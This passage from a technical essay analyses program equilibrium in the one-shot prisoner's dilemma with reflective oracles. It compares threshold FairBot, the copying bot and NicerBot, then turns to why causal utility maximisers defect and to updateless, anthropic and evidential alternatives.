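Threshold FairBot is therefore exploitable, since it can cooperate with a higher probability than its opponent does. But its average payoff is never lower than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. FairBot cooperates only if r is at least 1/2, and its payoff is then at least 1 + 3/2 − 1 = 1.5. If r is lower, FairBot defects and gets 1 + 3r, which is at least 1.

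More seriously, two threshold FairBots are not a program equilibrium with any reflective oracle. Even when the oracle's answers lead to (1, 1), a player can raise their payoff from 3 to 3.49 by switching to the program that cooperates 51% of the time.

The copying bot gives no such opportunity. It cooperates with probability 0.51 against the same opponent, and both players earn 1 + 2(0.51) = 2.02. If an opponent lowers its probability of cooperating by d, it gains d from its own change but loses 3d because the copying bot lowers its probability by d too. An opponent that cooperates with probability r always earns 1 + 2r against the copying bot, so no program can earn more than 3 against it.

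Whether two copying bots are a program equilibrium depends on the oracle. If the oracle chooses (1, 1), both players earn 3 and neither can gain by switching. If it chooses any lower q, each player earns 1 + 2q and would do better to submit CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally and is certain to earn 3 against a copying bot. This suggests adding some unconditional cooperation to the copying bot.

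### Adding unconditional cooperation to the threshold rule

Suppose that threshold FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise follows the oracle's answer as before. It now cooperates with probability ε when the answer is 0 and with probability 1 when the answer is 1. This small chance of cooperation is meant to start both copies cooperating.

Mutual defection with occasional cooperation is still a fixed point if each copy of FairBot cooperates with probability ε regardless of the oracle's answer, as long as ε is below one half. When both copies cooperate with probability ε, the oracle must tell each one that the other's probability of cooperating is not above one half. Neither copy then has any other reason to cooperate, so both probabilities stay at ε, and each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε.

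The other two fixed points also remain. At (1, 1), the oracle answers 1 to both copies. At (½, ½), it answers 1 with some probability x, and each copy cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, which must equal ½. For ε = 0.1, this gives x = 4/9.

If ε is above one half, each copy cooperates more than half the time whatever the oracle answers. The oracle must then answer 1 for both copies, so (1, 1) is the only fixed point. But the bot also cooperates with DefectBot more than half the time, so it earns 1 − ε (less than 0.5) while DefectBot earns 1 + 3ε (more than 2.5).

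We could instead keep ε small and lower the threshold to t, so that the bot asks whether its opponent cooperates with probability above t. If t is below ε, each copy cooperates with probability above t whatever the oracle answers. The oracle must therefore answer 1 to both copies, and again only (1, 1) remains.

The lower threshold makes the bot much easier to exploit. If an opponent cooperates with probability just above t, the bot always cooperates, so the opponent earns just under 4 − t and the bot earns just over 3t. With a threshold of 1/2, the bot earned about 1.5. If t is below 1/3, the bot can earn less than 1, which is worse than it would do by always defecting.

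The table compares these settings. For the two payoffs against an exploiter, the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability just above the threshold.

| ε | Threshold t | Each copy's payoff at the fixed points | Bot and DefectBot | Bot and exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 and 1 | about 1.5 and 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2, 2 or 3 | 0.9 and 1.3 | about 1.5 and 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 and 2.8 | about 1.5 and 3.5 |
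| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.9 and 1.3 | about 0.15 and 3.95 |

Raising the threshold to t = 0.99 has the opposite effect. An exploiter then earns at most about 3.01, hardly more than it would get by cooperating. But ε would have to be above 0.99 to remove the fixed point near mutual defection, and the bot would then be almost the same program as CooperateBot.

No combination of ε and t makes mutual cooperation a program equilibrium while guaranteeing that the copies cooperate. If t is below 1, an opponent that cooperates with probability just above t earns close to 4 − t, which is more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. Setting t to exactly 1 prevents this, but no program can cooperate with probability above 1, so the oracle may answer 0 even about CooperateBot. It may therefore also answer 0 to both copies.

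These repairs fail because of the shape of the bot's response function f(r), the probability that it cooperates when its opponent cooperates with probability r. For the threshold rule with an added ε, f(r) equals ε when r is below the threshold t and jumps to 1 when r is above it. An opponent above the threshold can therefore lower r toward t without reducing the bot's cooperation. Changing ε only changes the height of the jump, and changing t only moves it. The copying bot's response function, f(r) = r, has no jump, and NicerBot adds the ε chance of cooperation to this rule instead of the threshold rule.

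## How does a small chance of unconditional cooperation settle the outcome?

Jessica Taylor proposed NicerBot in a comment on a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, who had asked how players with a reflective oracle could reach outcomes other than Nash equilibria. With a small probability ε, NicerBot cooperates without consulting the oracle. Otherwise it acts as the copying bot and cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. Taylor presented it as the counterpart of FairBot for players with reflective oracles.

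If the opponent cooperates with probability r, NicerBot's response function is

f(r) = ε + (1 − ε)r.

NicerBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, and it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and the opponent cooperates half the time, NicerBot cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9(0.5) = 0.55.

The arithmetic is simpler in terms of defection. NicerBot defects only if it doesn't cooperate outright, which has probability 1 − ε, and the copying step then comes out as defection, which has probability 1 − r. Therefore

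1 − q = (1 − ε)(1 − r).

The quantities 1 − q and 1 − r measure each player's distance from full cooperation. NicerBot's distance is a fixed fraction of its opponent's.

### A single fixed point

Two NicerBots with identical source code and the same ε are the same machine with the same input, so they cooperate with the same probability q. That probability must satisfy

q = ε + (1 − ε)q.

Subtracting (1 − ε)q from both sides leaves εq = ε, so q = 1 for any positive ε. The bots therefore fully cooperate under every reflective oracle. For two copying bots, the equation was q = q, which every probability satisfies.

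The two programs need not have the same text or the same ε. Let one NicerBot cooperate outright with probability ε₁ and the other with probability ε₂. Then

1 − q = (1 − ε₁)(1 − r)

1 − r = (1 − ε₂)(1 − q)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 − q = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − q). If at least one of ε₁ and ε₂ is positive, the factor (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) is less than 1, so the equation holds only if 1 − q is zero. Both bots therefore cooperate with certainty, even when NicerBot plays a plain copying bot, whose ε is zero.

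No probability of cooperation below 1 is consistent, because a NicerBot responds to any such probability with a higher one. If two NicerBots with ε = 0.1 start at full defection and repeatedly respond to each other's latest probability, their probabilities of cooperating rise to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. Each response multiplies the gap between the probability and 1 by 0.9, or in general by 1 − ε. After 44 responses the gap is less than 0.01.

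The oracle's answers must fit a fixed point, meaning a pair of probabilities that another round would leave unchanged, even though the oracle does not carry out the rounds. Every round shrinks any positive distance, so only the pair where the distance is zero can be a fixed point. The existence theorem for reflective oracles guarantees that there is one.

The oracle's answers to the two bots are also fixed. The copying procedure asks only about thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, and each bot cooperates with probability 1, so the oracle must always answer 1.

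NicerBot does not settle the outcome against every bot that would like to cooperate, however. Against threshold FairBot, with ε = 0.1, there are three fixed points:

- Both bots always cooperate.
- Threshold FairBot always defects, and NicerBot cooperates with probability 0.1. The oracle correctly reports that NicerBot's probability is below one half.
- NicerBot cooperates with probability exactly one half, and threshold FairBot cooperates with probability 4/9.

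When threshold FairBot always defects, it earns 1.3 and NicerBot earns 0.9. Only an ε above one half would rule this out, as it did for two threshold FairBots.

### What the opponent gains by cooperating

An opponent that cooperates with probability r earns 1 + 3q − r. Substituting NicerBot's response for q gives

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)r.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff increases with r, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, the opponent earns 3 whatever it does. If ε is higher, it does best by always defecting.

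When the opponent lowers its probability of cooperating by d, it gains d directly. NicerBot then lowers its own probability by only (1 − ε)d, because with probability ε it cooperates regardless of what the opponent does. The opponent loses 3(1 − ε)d as a result, which is at least as large as its gain when ε is at most 2/3.

Two NicerBots with a positive ε of at most 2/3 are therefore a program equilibrium, whichever reflective oracle the players have. The opponent's program can query the oracle, flip coins or inspect NicerBot's source code, but it still cooperates with some probability r and can't earn more than 3. Two copying bots were an equilibrium only if the oracle's answers led both to cooperate with certainty.

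The bound agrees with a result about the ε-grounded FairBot, the version that runs its opponent's program instead of querying an oracle. Oesterheld states in his 2022 note that two such bots form an equilibrium, and both cooperate, if each ε is between 0 and 2/3 and at least one is positive.

The argument requires every submitted program to halt with probability 1. If a program never halts, the oracle may assign it any value from 0 to 1. If the oracle assigns 1, NicerBot always cooperates, and the opponent would earn 4 under a rule that treats never halting as defection. The rules must exclude such programs or give them a low enough payoff.

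DefectBot earns 1 + 3ε against NicerBot, which earns 1 − ε. The table gives these payoffs for three values of ε. Its last column shows how many responses two copies would need to go from full defection to within 0.01 of full cooperation.

| ε | NicerBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff | Opponent's loss from always defecting instead of always cooperating | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
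| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.97 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

DefectBot is also the worst opponent for NicerBot. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability r, NicerBot earns 1 − ε + (2 + ε)r, which is lowest at r = 0. With ε = 0.1, NicerBot earns more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1 once its opponent cooperates about 5% of the time. The opponent earns 4ε(1 − r) more than NicerBot, so its advantage shrinks as it cooperates more.

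With an exact oracle, two copies cooperate fully for any ε above zero, so the slow convergence at ε = 0.01 does not matter and there is no reason to choose a large ε.

Some strategies for repeated games also lose slightly to DefectBot. Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) likens his ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, where the bot's small chance of unconditional cooperation plays the same role as the first round. In his interview with Filan, he points out that tit for tat loses slightly to a constant defector in the first round, and that the corresponding program is exploitable to the same degree.

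The numbers for NicerBot match those for tit for tat in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and so lasts 1/ε rounds on average. A constant defector earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + 1/ε. Dividing by the expected number of rounds gives 1 + 3ε, which is what DefectBot earns against NicerBot.

### Which response functions work

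NicerBot's formula is only one way to make full cooperation the sole outcome between copies. Consider any bot whose probability of cooperating depends only on its opponent's probability r, through some response function f. Full cooperation is the only fixed point between two copies if

f(1) = 1, and f(r) > r for every r below 1.

To prove this, let the two copies cooperate with probabilities q and r, which may differ. Then q = f(r) ≥ r and r = f(q) ≥ q, so q = r and f(r) = r. Since f(r) > r whenever r < 1, both probabilities must be 1.

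The same proof works for two different bots with response functions f and g if f meets the condition above, g(1) = 1, and g(q) is never less than q. So a plain copying bot also cooperates with NicerBot. The copying bot never cooperates less than its opponent, and NicerBot always cooperates more than its opponent unless its opponent already cooperates fully.

A further condition concerns incentives. If f(1) = 1, an opponent that always cooperates earns 3. An opponent that cooperates with probability r earns 1 + 3f(r) − r, and this is no more than 3 exactly when

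f(r) ≤ (2 + r)/3.

The two conditions limit how a bot can respond to partial defection. If its opponent defects with probability d, the bot must defect with probability at least d/3 and less than d. Below d/3, the opponent would profit from defecting sometimes. If the bot matched some positive d exactly, two copies of it could both keep defecting with that probability.

The graph of f must stay above the diagonal until r = 1 and on or below the straight line from 2/3 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 1. NicerBot's graph is also a straight line that ends at 1. It lies on the diagonal when ε = 0 and rises with ε, reaching the upper limit when ε = 2/3.

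In the following comparison, ε is 0.1. The floor rule copies the opponent but never cooperates with probability below ε. The square-root rule draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and cooperates if U² is below r, which happens with probability √r. The two-chance rule runs the copying procedure twice and cooperates if either run results in cooperation.

| Rule | f(r) | Probabilities at which two copies can settle | Opponent's best r |
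|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bot | r | Any from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Floor | The larger of 0.1 and r | Any from 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| NicerBot | 0.1 + 0.9r | Only 1 | 1 |
| Square root | √r | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Two chances | 2r − r² | 0 or 1 | 5/6 |

The floor rule cooperates with DefectBot as often as NicerBot does, but it removes only the fixed points below 0.1, because above that level it copies its opponent's probability of cooperating. NicerBot adds some cooperation at every level below 1, so the only fixed point for two copies of it is at 1, where both always cooperate.

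The two-chance rule punishes defection too little when the opponent almost always cooperates. If the opponent defects with probability 1/6, the bot defects with probability only 1/36, which is half the required 1/18 (a third of 1/6). The opponent then earns about 3.08.

The response function of a threshold rule jumps at the threshold. The oracle's answer is free there, so the response can take any value between the lower and upper levels, and all of these values must meet the conditions. Threshold FairBot with a small added ε fails even away from the jump, because its response is below r whenever r is between ε and the threshold.

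### The cost of guaranteed cooperation

NicerBot is slightly exploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. No bot that reads only its opponent's probability of cooperating can avoid this and still guarantee cooperation with a copy of itself.

A fully unexploitable bot never cooperates with a higher probability than its opponent, so f(r) is at most r for every r, and f(0) = 0. If two copies of the bot both always defect, each faces an opponent with r = 0 and responds by defecting, so mutual defection is a fixed point. By the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues about answers fixed in advance, some reflective oracle gives the corresponding answers, and with that oracle the copies never cooperate.

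This proof needs only f(0) = 0, meaning that the bot never cooperates with DefectBot. The square-root rule also has this property, so its copies can be stuck at mutual defection even though the rule is quite exploitable. It cooperates with probability 0.5 when its opponent cooperates with probability 0.25.

A copy that is certain to defect and a DefectBot both have r = 0, so a bot that reads only r must treat them the same way. NicerBot loses a little against DefectBot in exchange for ruling out mutual defection with its copy. The programmer can make this loss as small as they like, as long as it isn't zero.

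The proof need not apply to a bot with more information about its opponent. For example, a bot could cooperate whenever the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise act as the copying bot. It would be unexploitable and would always cooperate with exact copies. But if someone added a blank space to one copy, both programs would act as copying bots, and the oracle could again assign any probability from 0 to 1. The proof also doesn't apply to the bots in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, which read a chain of predictions about predictions instead of the single number r.

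### Two bots called NicerBot

Taylor's NicerBot is a best response to itself when ε is no higher than 2/3, because no program earns more than 3 against it and another NicerBot earns exactly 3. Scott Garrabrant also writes in that post that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, which seems to contradict the equilibrium result.

The likely explanation is that the definitions differ. Garrabrant describes NicerBot as cooperating with a probability that is higher by ε than the probability it expects of its opponent, and *Pavlov Generalizes*, a later forum post, defines it the same way. Its response function is then r + ε, capped at 1.

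Taylor's bot and this additive version both cooperate with DefectBot with probability ε, and both always cooperate with CooperateBot. Two copies of the additive version also have full cooperation as their only fixed point, because r + ε is above r until r reaches its maximum. *Pavlov Generalizes* adds ε to prevent two copies from settling at an arbitrary probability, and either definition achieves this.

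The incentives differ, however. Against the additive version, an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε already gets full cooperation in return. Its payoff is

1 + 3 − (1 − ε) = 3 + ε,

while another copy of the additive bot would earn only 3. Garrabrant's claim is therefore correct about the bot he describes.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9. Taylor's NicerBot then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9(0.9) = 0.91, and the opponent earns 1 + 3(0.91) − 0.9 = 2.83, which is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating with certainty. The additive version cooperates with certainty, so the opponent earns 3.1 and the bot only 2.7.

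The additive version fails for the same reason as the threshold rule, though on a much smaller scale. Its response is flat between 1 − ε and 1, so the opponent can lower its cooperation over that range without making the bot cooperate less. The opponent gains at most ε, because its payoff below that range is 1 + 3ε + 2r, which falls as r falls. With ε = 0.01, two additive bots are within 0.01 of an equilibrium but not exactly in one.

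In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld draws a similar distinction between bots that sometimes cooperate outright and bots that are always slightly more cooperative than their opponents. He isn't sure how the two approaches play out. He expects the first, combined with punishment, to be enough for working out which equilibria are possible, but he imagines that a robust strategy would sometimes move in a slightly more cooperative direction. For the prisoner's dilemma with these two response functions, only outright cooperation gives an exact equilibrium.

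Garrabrant may instead have meant that NicerBot does not choose the best action given its prediction. If NicerBot predicts that its copy will certainly cooperate, and treats this prediction as fixed, then defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. The claim would then be true of both versions. This reading also fits his further complaint that NicerBot does not look like something a general decision theory would produce.

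But on this reading the objection applies to any bot that cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, including the alternatives Garrabrant then proposes, so it is not specific to NicerBot. The difference in definition therefore seems the better explanation, although his brief remark does not settle the question.

### Rounding errors

NicerBot can copy its opponent's probability r exactly by comparing r with a random number digit by digit. A programmer might find it simpler to estimate r by binary search and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/N, but this small error can be surprisingly harmful.

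Suppose N = 100, ε = 0.01, and both copies cooperate with probability 0.604. Each copy rounds this to 0.60, and then cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99(0.60) = 0.604. The probability therefore stays at 0.604, and each copy earns about 2.21 instead of 3.

Without rounding, a copy would respond to 0.604 with a probability of about 0.608. This upward step of 0.004 rules out the fixed point, and rounding down by 0.004 cancels it. In general the upward step is ε(1 − q), which is small when ε is small and shrinks further as the copies approach full cooperation.

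To find how far from full cooperation the copies can be, let e be the amount by which rounding lowers the probability. The condition for a fixed point is then

1 − q = (1 − ε)(1 − q + e),

which gives 1 − q = (1 − ε)e/ε. Rounding to the nearest multiple lowers the probability by at most 1/(2N), so false fixed points can be as far from full cooperation as

(1 − ε)/(2Nε).

NicerBot thus magnifies an error in its estimate by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 for ε = 0.01, 9 for ε = 0.1, and 1 for ε = 0.5. With ε = 0.01 and N = 100, two copies can be stuck about 0.5 away from full cooperation. With N = 10,000, they are at most about 0.005 away.

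| ε | Rounded values below 1 at which copies can stick | Lowest fixed point, N = 100 | Lowest fixed point, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.505 | 0.99505 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.955 | 0.99955 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |

The number of values at which the copies can get stuck does not depend on N. If the rounded value is j steps of 1/N below 1, the increase from it is jε/N, and the copies are stuck when this is at most half a step, 1/(2N). So j can be at most 1/(2ε). A finer grid only moves these values closer to 1.

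A small ε limits the loss to DefectBot but makes cooperation between copies more sensitive to error, which is a reason not to make ε too small when the bot's estimates are imprecise. Similarly, the bots in Armstrong's post estimate probabilities to within δ and need ε to be much larger than δ. Greater precision takes little extra work, though, since going from N = 100 to N = 10,000 adds only seven binary-search questions.

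If the bot always rounds up, its response is at least ε + (1 − ε)r, which is above r whenever r is below 1, so full cooperation is again the only fixed point, no matter how coarse the grid is. But an opponent that cooperates with probability just above 1 − 1/N then gets full cooperation and earns almost 3 + 1/N, or about 3.01 for N = 100.

The same applies to a bot that uses the exact copying procedure but gives up after ten rounds, which happens once in 1,024 runs. If it cooperates when it gives up, it in effect rounds up, and two copies always cooperate. If it defects when it gives up, it rounds down. With ε = 0.01, the copies can then be stuck at a cooperation probability as low as about 0.90. They can never reach full cooperation, because the procedure occasionally runs out of rounds even against an opponent that always cooperates.

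An opponent can cause a similar loss deliberately. Suppose a bot cooperates with NicerBot's probability of cooperating minus δ, or never cooperates if that would be negative. If δ is less than ε, this bot cooperates with probability 1 − δ/ε at the only fixed point. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it cooperates half the time and NicerBot cooperates with probability 0.55. The less generous bot earns 2.15 and NicerBot earns 1.95, both less than the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation. If δ is 0.1 or more, the less generous bot always defects. Against the plain copying bot, any positive δ makes both players always defect.

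## Why do utility maximisers with the same oracle still defect?

NicerBot cooperates by following a rule that doesn't involve payoffs. A more common design gives a player the payoffs and has it choose the action that earns the most. Fallenstein and colleagues define such a player, which uses a reflective oracle. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it always defects, even against an exact copy of itself or NicerBot.

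This player follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause. To judge an action, it works out what would happen if it took that action and everything the action doesn't influence stayed the same.

### Choosing an action with one oracle call

Fallenstein and colleagues represent the player's surroundings by a world program W, an oracle machine that simulates everything relevant and returns an outcome. W includes the player's own program, A, and the programs of any opponents. If the player is unsure about its world, W starts by picking one of the player's hypotheses at random, with the probability the player assigns to it.

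The player uses a counterfactual program, W_A(a), to compare actions. It runs the world program W, but uses a in place of A's output as the player's action. In the paper's example, the player receives $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1, so W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15, regardless of what A actually outputs.

A utility function u assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1. The player should output 1 if W_A(1) has the higher expected utility and 0 if W_A(0) does. It can't estimate these averages by running both programs many times, because an opponent that did the same would start an infinite regress. Instead, the player uses a machine E, which runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) once each and then outputs 1 with probability

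(u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1)/2.

The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result always gives a valid probability. The player's whole program is then a single query about E:

A = O(E, 0.5)

In the example, dividing the dollar amounts by 20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below one half, so the oracle must answer 0, and the player gets $20.

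Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that A returns a utility-maximising action if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 0.5). This holds because, averaged over the random outcomes of the two runs, E outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below one half exactly when action 0 does. The reflection conditions therefore require the oracle to answer with the better action. If the two are equally good, the oracle may give any mixture of answers, and both actions are optimal. A player with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better of them with the third, and so on.

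### Several maximisers in one world

Opponents need no special treatment because they are already in the world program. With several maximisers, each player i has its own machine Eᵢ, which replaces only that player's action and runs the other players' programs as usual. Each of those programs makes one oracle call and halts, so Eᵢ halts too.

Let sᵢ be the probability that player i outputs 1. By Theorem 4.1, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on every player's query (Eᵢ, 0.5). In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to the others' strategies. By Theorem 3.1, player i meets this condition exactly when the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 0.5). The oracle's answers to separate calls are independent, so the players also randomise independently, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

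Every reflective oracle therefore leads the maximisers to a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game has a reflective oracle that produces it, by the theorem about answers fixed in advance. If the game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach.

In matching pennies, these maximisers follow the same rules as two of the earlier bots. Let 1 mean heads, and suppose the player who wants to match earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the other player chooses heads with probability s, heads earns s on average and tails earns 1 − s. E₁ outputs 1 with probability (s − (1 − s) + 1)/2 = s. So the player who wants to match chooses heads if s is above one half and tails if it is below, which is threshold FairBot's rule. By the same calculation, the other player follows the contrary bot's rule.

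Threshold FairBot thus behaves like a maximiser that earns its payoff by matching. The prisoner's dilemma rewards something else.

### The maximiser in the prisoner's dilemma

As before, 1 means cooperate and 0 means defect. Dividing the standard payoffs by 4 puts them between 0 and 1. E runs the game twice, once with the maximiser cooperating and once with it defecting. An opponent that randomises may make different moves in the two runs, so there are four cases.

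| Opponent's move when the maximiser cooperates | Opponent's move when the maximiser defects | Difference in utility | Chance that E outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3/4 − 1 = −1/4 | 0.375 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 | 0.375 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

If the opponent cooperates with probability r, the last two cases each have probability r(1 − r). Since they are equally likely, their values of 0.75 and 0 average to 0.375. E therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.375 overall and 0, meaning defect, with probability 0.625. This holds for every r, so the oracle must always answer 0.

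The maximiser therefore makes the same moves as DefectBot against every opponent that halts. Two copies of it defect and earn 1 each. Unlike two threshold FairBots, they have no other fixed point, because mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The maximiser earns 1 + 3ε against NicerBot, or 1.3 if ε is 0.1. CooperateBot earns 3 against the same opponent, even though it ignores the payoffs.

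### Choosing an action or choosing a program

The maximiser defects because its move changes between E's two runs but NicerBot's probability of cooperating does not. NicerBot has the maximiser's source code and queries the oracle about the program A. W_A(1) replaces the maximiser's move in the game, but NicerBot's query is still about A, which defects. With ε = 0.1, NicerBot therefore cooperates with probability 0.1 in both runs, so cooperating would earn the maximiser 3(0.1) = 0.3 and defecting earns 1.3.

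The numbers are different for a person choosing which program to submit. If they submit CooperateBot, NicerBot receives different source code, and the oracle reports a probability of 1.

| What changes | NicerBot's chance of cooperating | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action, with the maximiser's program fixed | 0.1 in both cases | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| The program, from DefectBot to CooperateBot | 0.1 with DefectBot, 1 with CooperateBot | 3 | 1.3 |

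For any ε, switching from defection to cooperation loses 1 if only the action changes, and gains 2 − 3ε if the program changes.

The oracle's report about NicerBot is correct, and given that report, the maximiser earns 1 more by defecting. But a programmer who also follows causal decision theory would not submit the maximiser against NicerBot. The programmer's choice causally determines which program NicerBot reads, so the programmer would submit one that cooperates.

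Fallenstein and colleagues relate their reflection conditions to self-ratification, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss as an extension of causal decision theory. An action self-ratifies if it is still causally best after the player updates on the evidence that they are taking it. In matching pennies against a perfect predictor, flipping a fair coin passes this test for the player who wants to match, but playing heads fails. Playing heads is evidence that the opponent has foreseen heads and chosen tails, in which case tails would have been better.

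Cooperating with NicerBot also fails the self-ratification test. If the maximiser learned that it was certain to cooperate, it could infer that NicerBot would certainly cooperate too, and defecting would then earn 4 while cooperating earned 3. Defecting passes the test, because a maximiser that knows it will defect expects 1.3 from defecting and 0.3 from cooperating. Self-ratification updates the prediction of NicerBot's move but then holds it fixed while comparing actions, so it cannot favour cooperation in this game.

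### Does NicerBot need a decision theory?

In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Garrabrant complains that NicerBot doesn't look like the product of a general decision theory. The maximiser's design, by contrast, works for any world program and any utility function. NicerBot's rule refers to one particular action and doesn't depend on the payoffs. If the payoff for mutual cooperation fell from 3 to 0.5, below the 1 for mutual defection, two NicerBots would still always cooperate, and each would get less than if both had defected.

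One reply is that program equilibrium, which Oesterheld introduces to Filan as a concept in game theory, concerns only which programs to submit and was never meant to supply a decision theory. A program can be a good choice no matter how its author came up with it. An ordinary causal maximiser outside the game could work out the payoffs and submit NicerBot.

This reply is enough to defend the claim that two NicerBots are a program equilibrium. It doesn't help a player that is already running and faces a game its programmer did not foresee. It also doesn't tell the programmer which equilibrium to aim for, since two maximisers are also a program equilibrium, as are two DefectBots. Garrabrant's list of open tasks includes building a decision theory for his prediction-based bots, as researchers had already done for proof-based ones.

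### Changing the oracle's answer

Updateless decision theory is one candidate. Roughly, an updateless player chooses as though it were deciding what its program outputs wherever the program runs or someone predicts it. Taylor tried to define such a player with reflective oracles. Her version of E compares a world in which the oracle always answers 1 to the query (E, 0.5) with one in which it always answers 0, instead of replacing the player's move.

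An exact copy makes the same query, so the forced answer changes both players' moves. Both cooperate in one world, for a utility of 3/4, and both defect in the other, for a utility of 1/4. E outputs 1 with probability (3/4 − 1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and the two copies cooperate.

The method fails when the opponent makes a different query. A copy with an extra blank space in its code queries the oracle about a slightly different machine, so the forced answer doesn't affect it. The player then finds, as the causal maximiser does, that defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. It also defects against NicerBot, whose queries are about A, not E. jessicata calls the formalism unsatisfactory because the player acts as if its decision determined only the actions of exact copies.

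Adjusting the oracle's other answers to agree with the forced one can make the altered oracle reflective too, but only if some reflective oracle gives the forced answer, and there may be none. For example, if a program always outputs 1, no reflective oracle can answer 0 when asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability above one half.

### Treating the prediction as a run of oneself

Another approach keeps causal decision theory and changes the player's beliefs about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) introduces this approach with Newcomb's problem. A player can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory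 recommends taking both boxes because the contents are already settled.

But if the predictor works by simulating the player, the player may be the simulation. Suppose the player thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player. Taking one box instead of both gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so the expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

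The same reasoning applies to NicerBot. With probability 1 − ε, NicerBot copies its opponent, which is equivalent to simulating the opponent once and repeating the simulated move. A player might be in that simulation, where it would gain 3 by cooperating because NicerBot would then cooperate in the real game. A real player loses 1 by cooperating.

The player still has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation. Generalised thirding weights each possibility by the expected number of times that the player's program runs there. In a game against NicerBot, there is one real run and, on average, 1 − ε simulated runs. Cooperating therefore has a weighted advantage of

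3(1 − ε) − 1 = 2 − 3ε,

which is exactly what a programmer gains by submitting CooperateBot instead of DefectBot. The player cooperates whenever ε is below 2/3.

Other beliefs can lead the player to the wrong choice. "Halfing" assigns probability ε to the case where NicerBot runs no simulation, and splits the remaining 1 − ε equally between the real player and the simulated one. With ε = 0.6, the player has a 0.2 chance of being simulated and a 0.8 chance of being real. The expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the player defects and earns 2.8, although a program that cooperated would earn 3.

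This agreement between thirding and the best choice of program is part of a general result. As Cooper and colleagues explain, Piccione and Rubinstein showed that if others depend on the player only through exact copies, the best policy to commit to in advance is consistent with causal decision theory and generalised thirding. Taylor proved a similar result in 2016 for memoryless environments, where a player sees only its current observation and can't recall earlier runs. Garrabrant suspected that her result would help show whether his framework is philosophically reasonable.

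The best policy is consistent with this kind of reasoning, but worse policies may be too. Suppose a bot simulates its opponent twice and cooperates only if both simulations cooperate. A program that always cooperates earns 3 against it. But if the player's policy is to defect, one simulated player can't change the outcome by cooperating, because the other still defects. So defecting is also consistent, though it earns only 1.

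Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to opponents that don't run simulations. The extension is exact if the opponent's response function has a certain polynomial form, and approximate if it is continuous. If the function is differentiable, they can use beliefs based on its slope at the player's current policy. None of these methods covers a response that jumps, as threshold FairBot's does at one half, and they show that for some discontinuous responses no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work.

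The approach also assumes that a simulated player cares about the real player's payoff. It describes which policies causal reasoning can support, but does not by itself give a program that uses a reflective oracle to find the best one.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

Evidential decision theory ranks each action by the payoff the player would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Let c be the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the player cooperates, and d the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the player defects. The expected payoff is 3c for cooperating and 1 + 3d for defecting, so the player cooperates if c − d is greater than 1/3.

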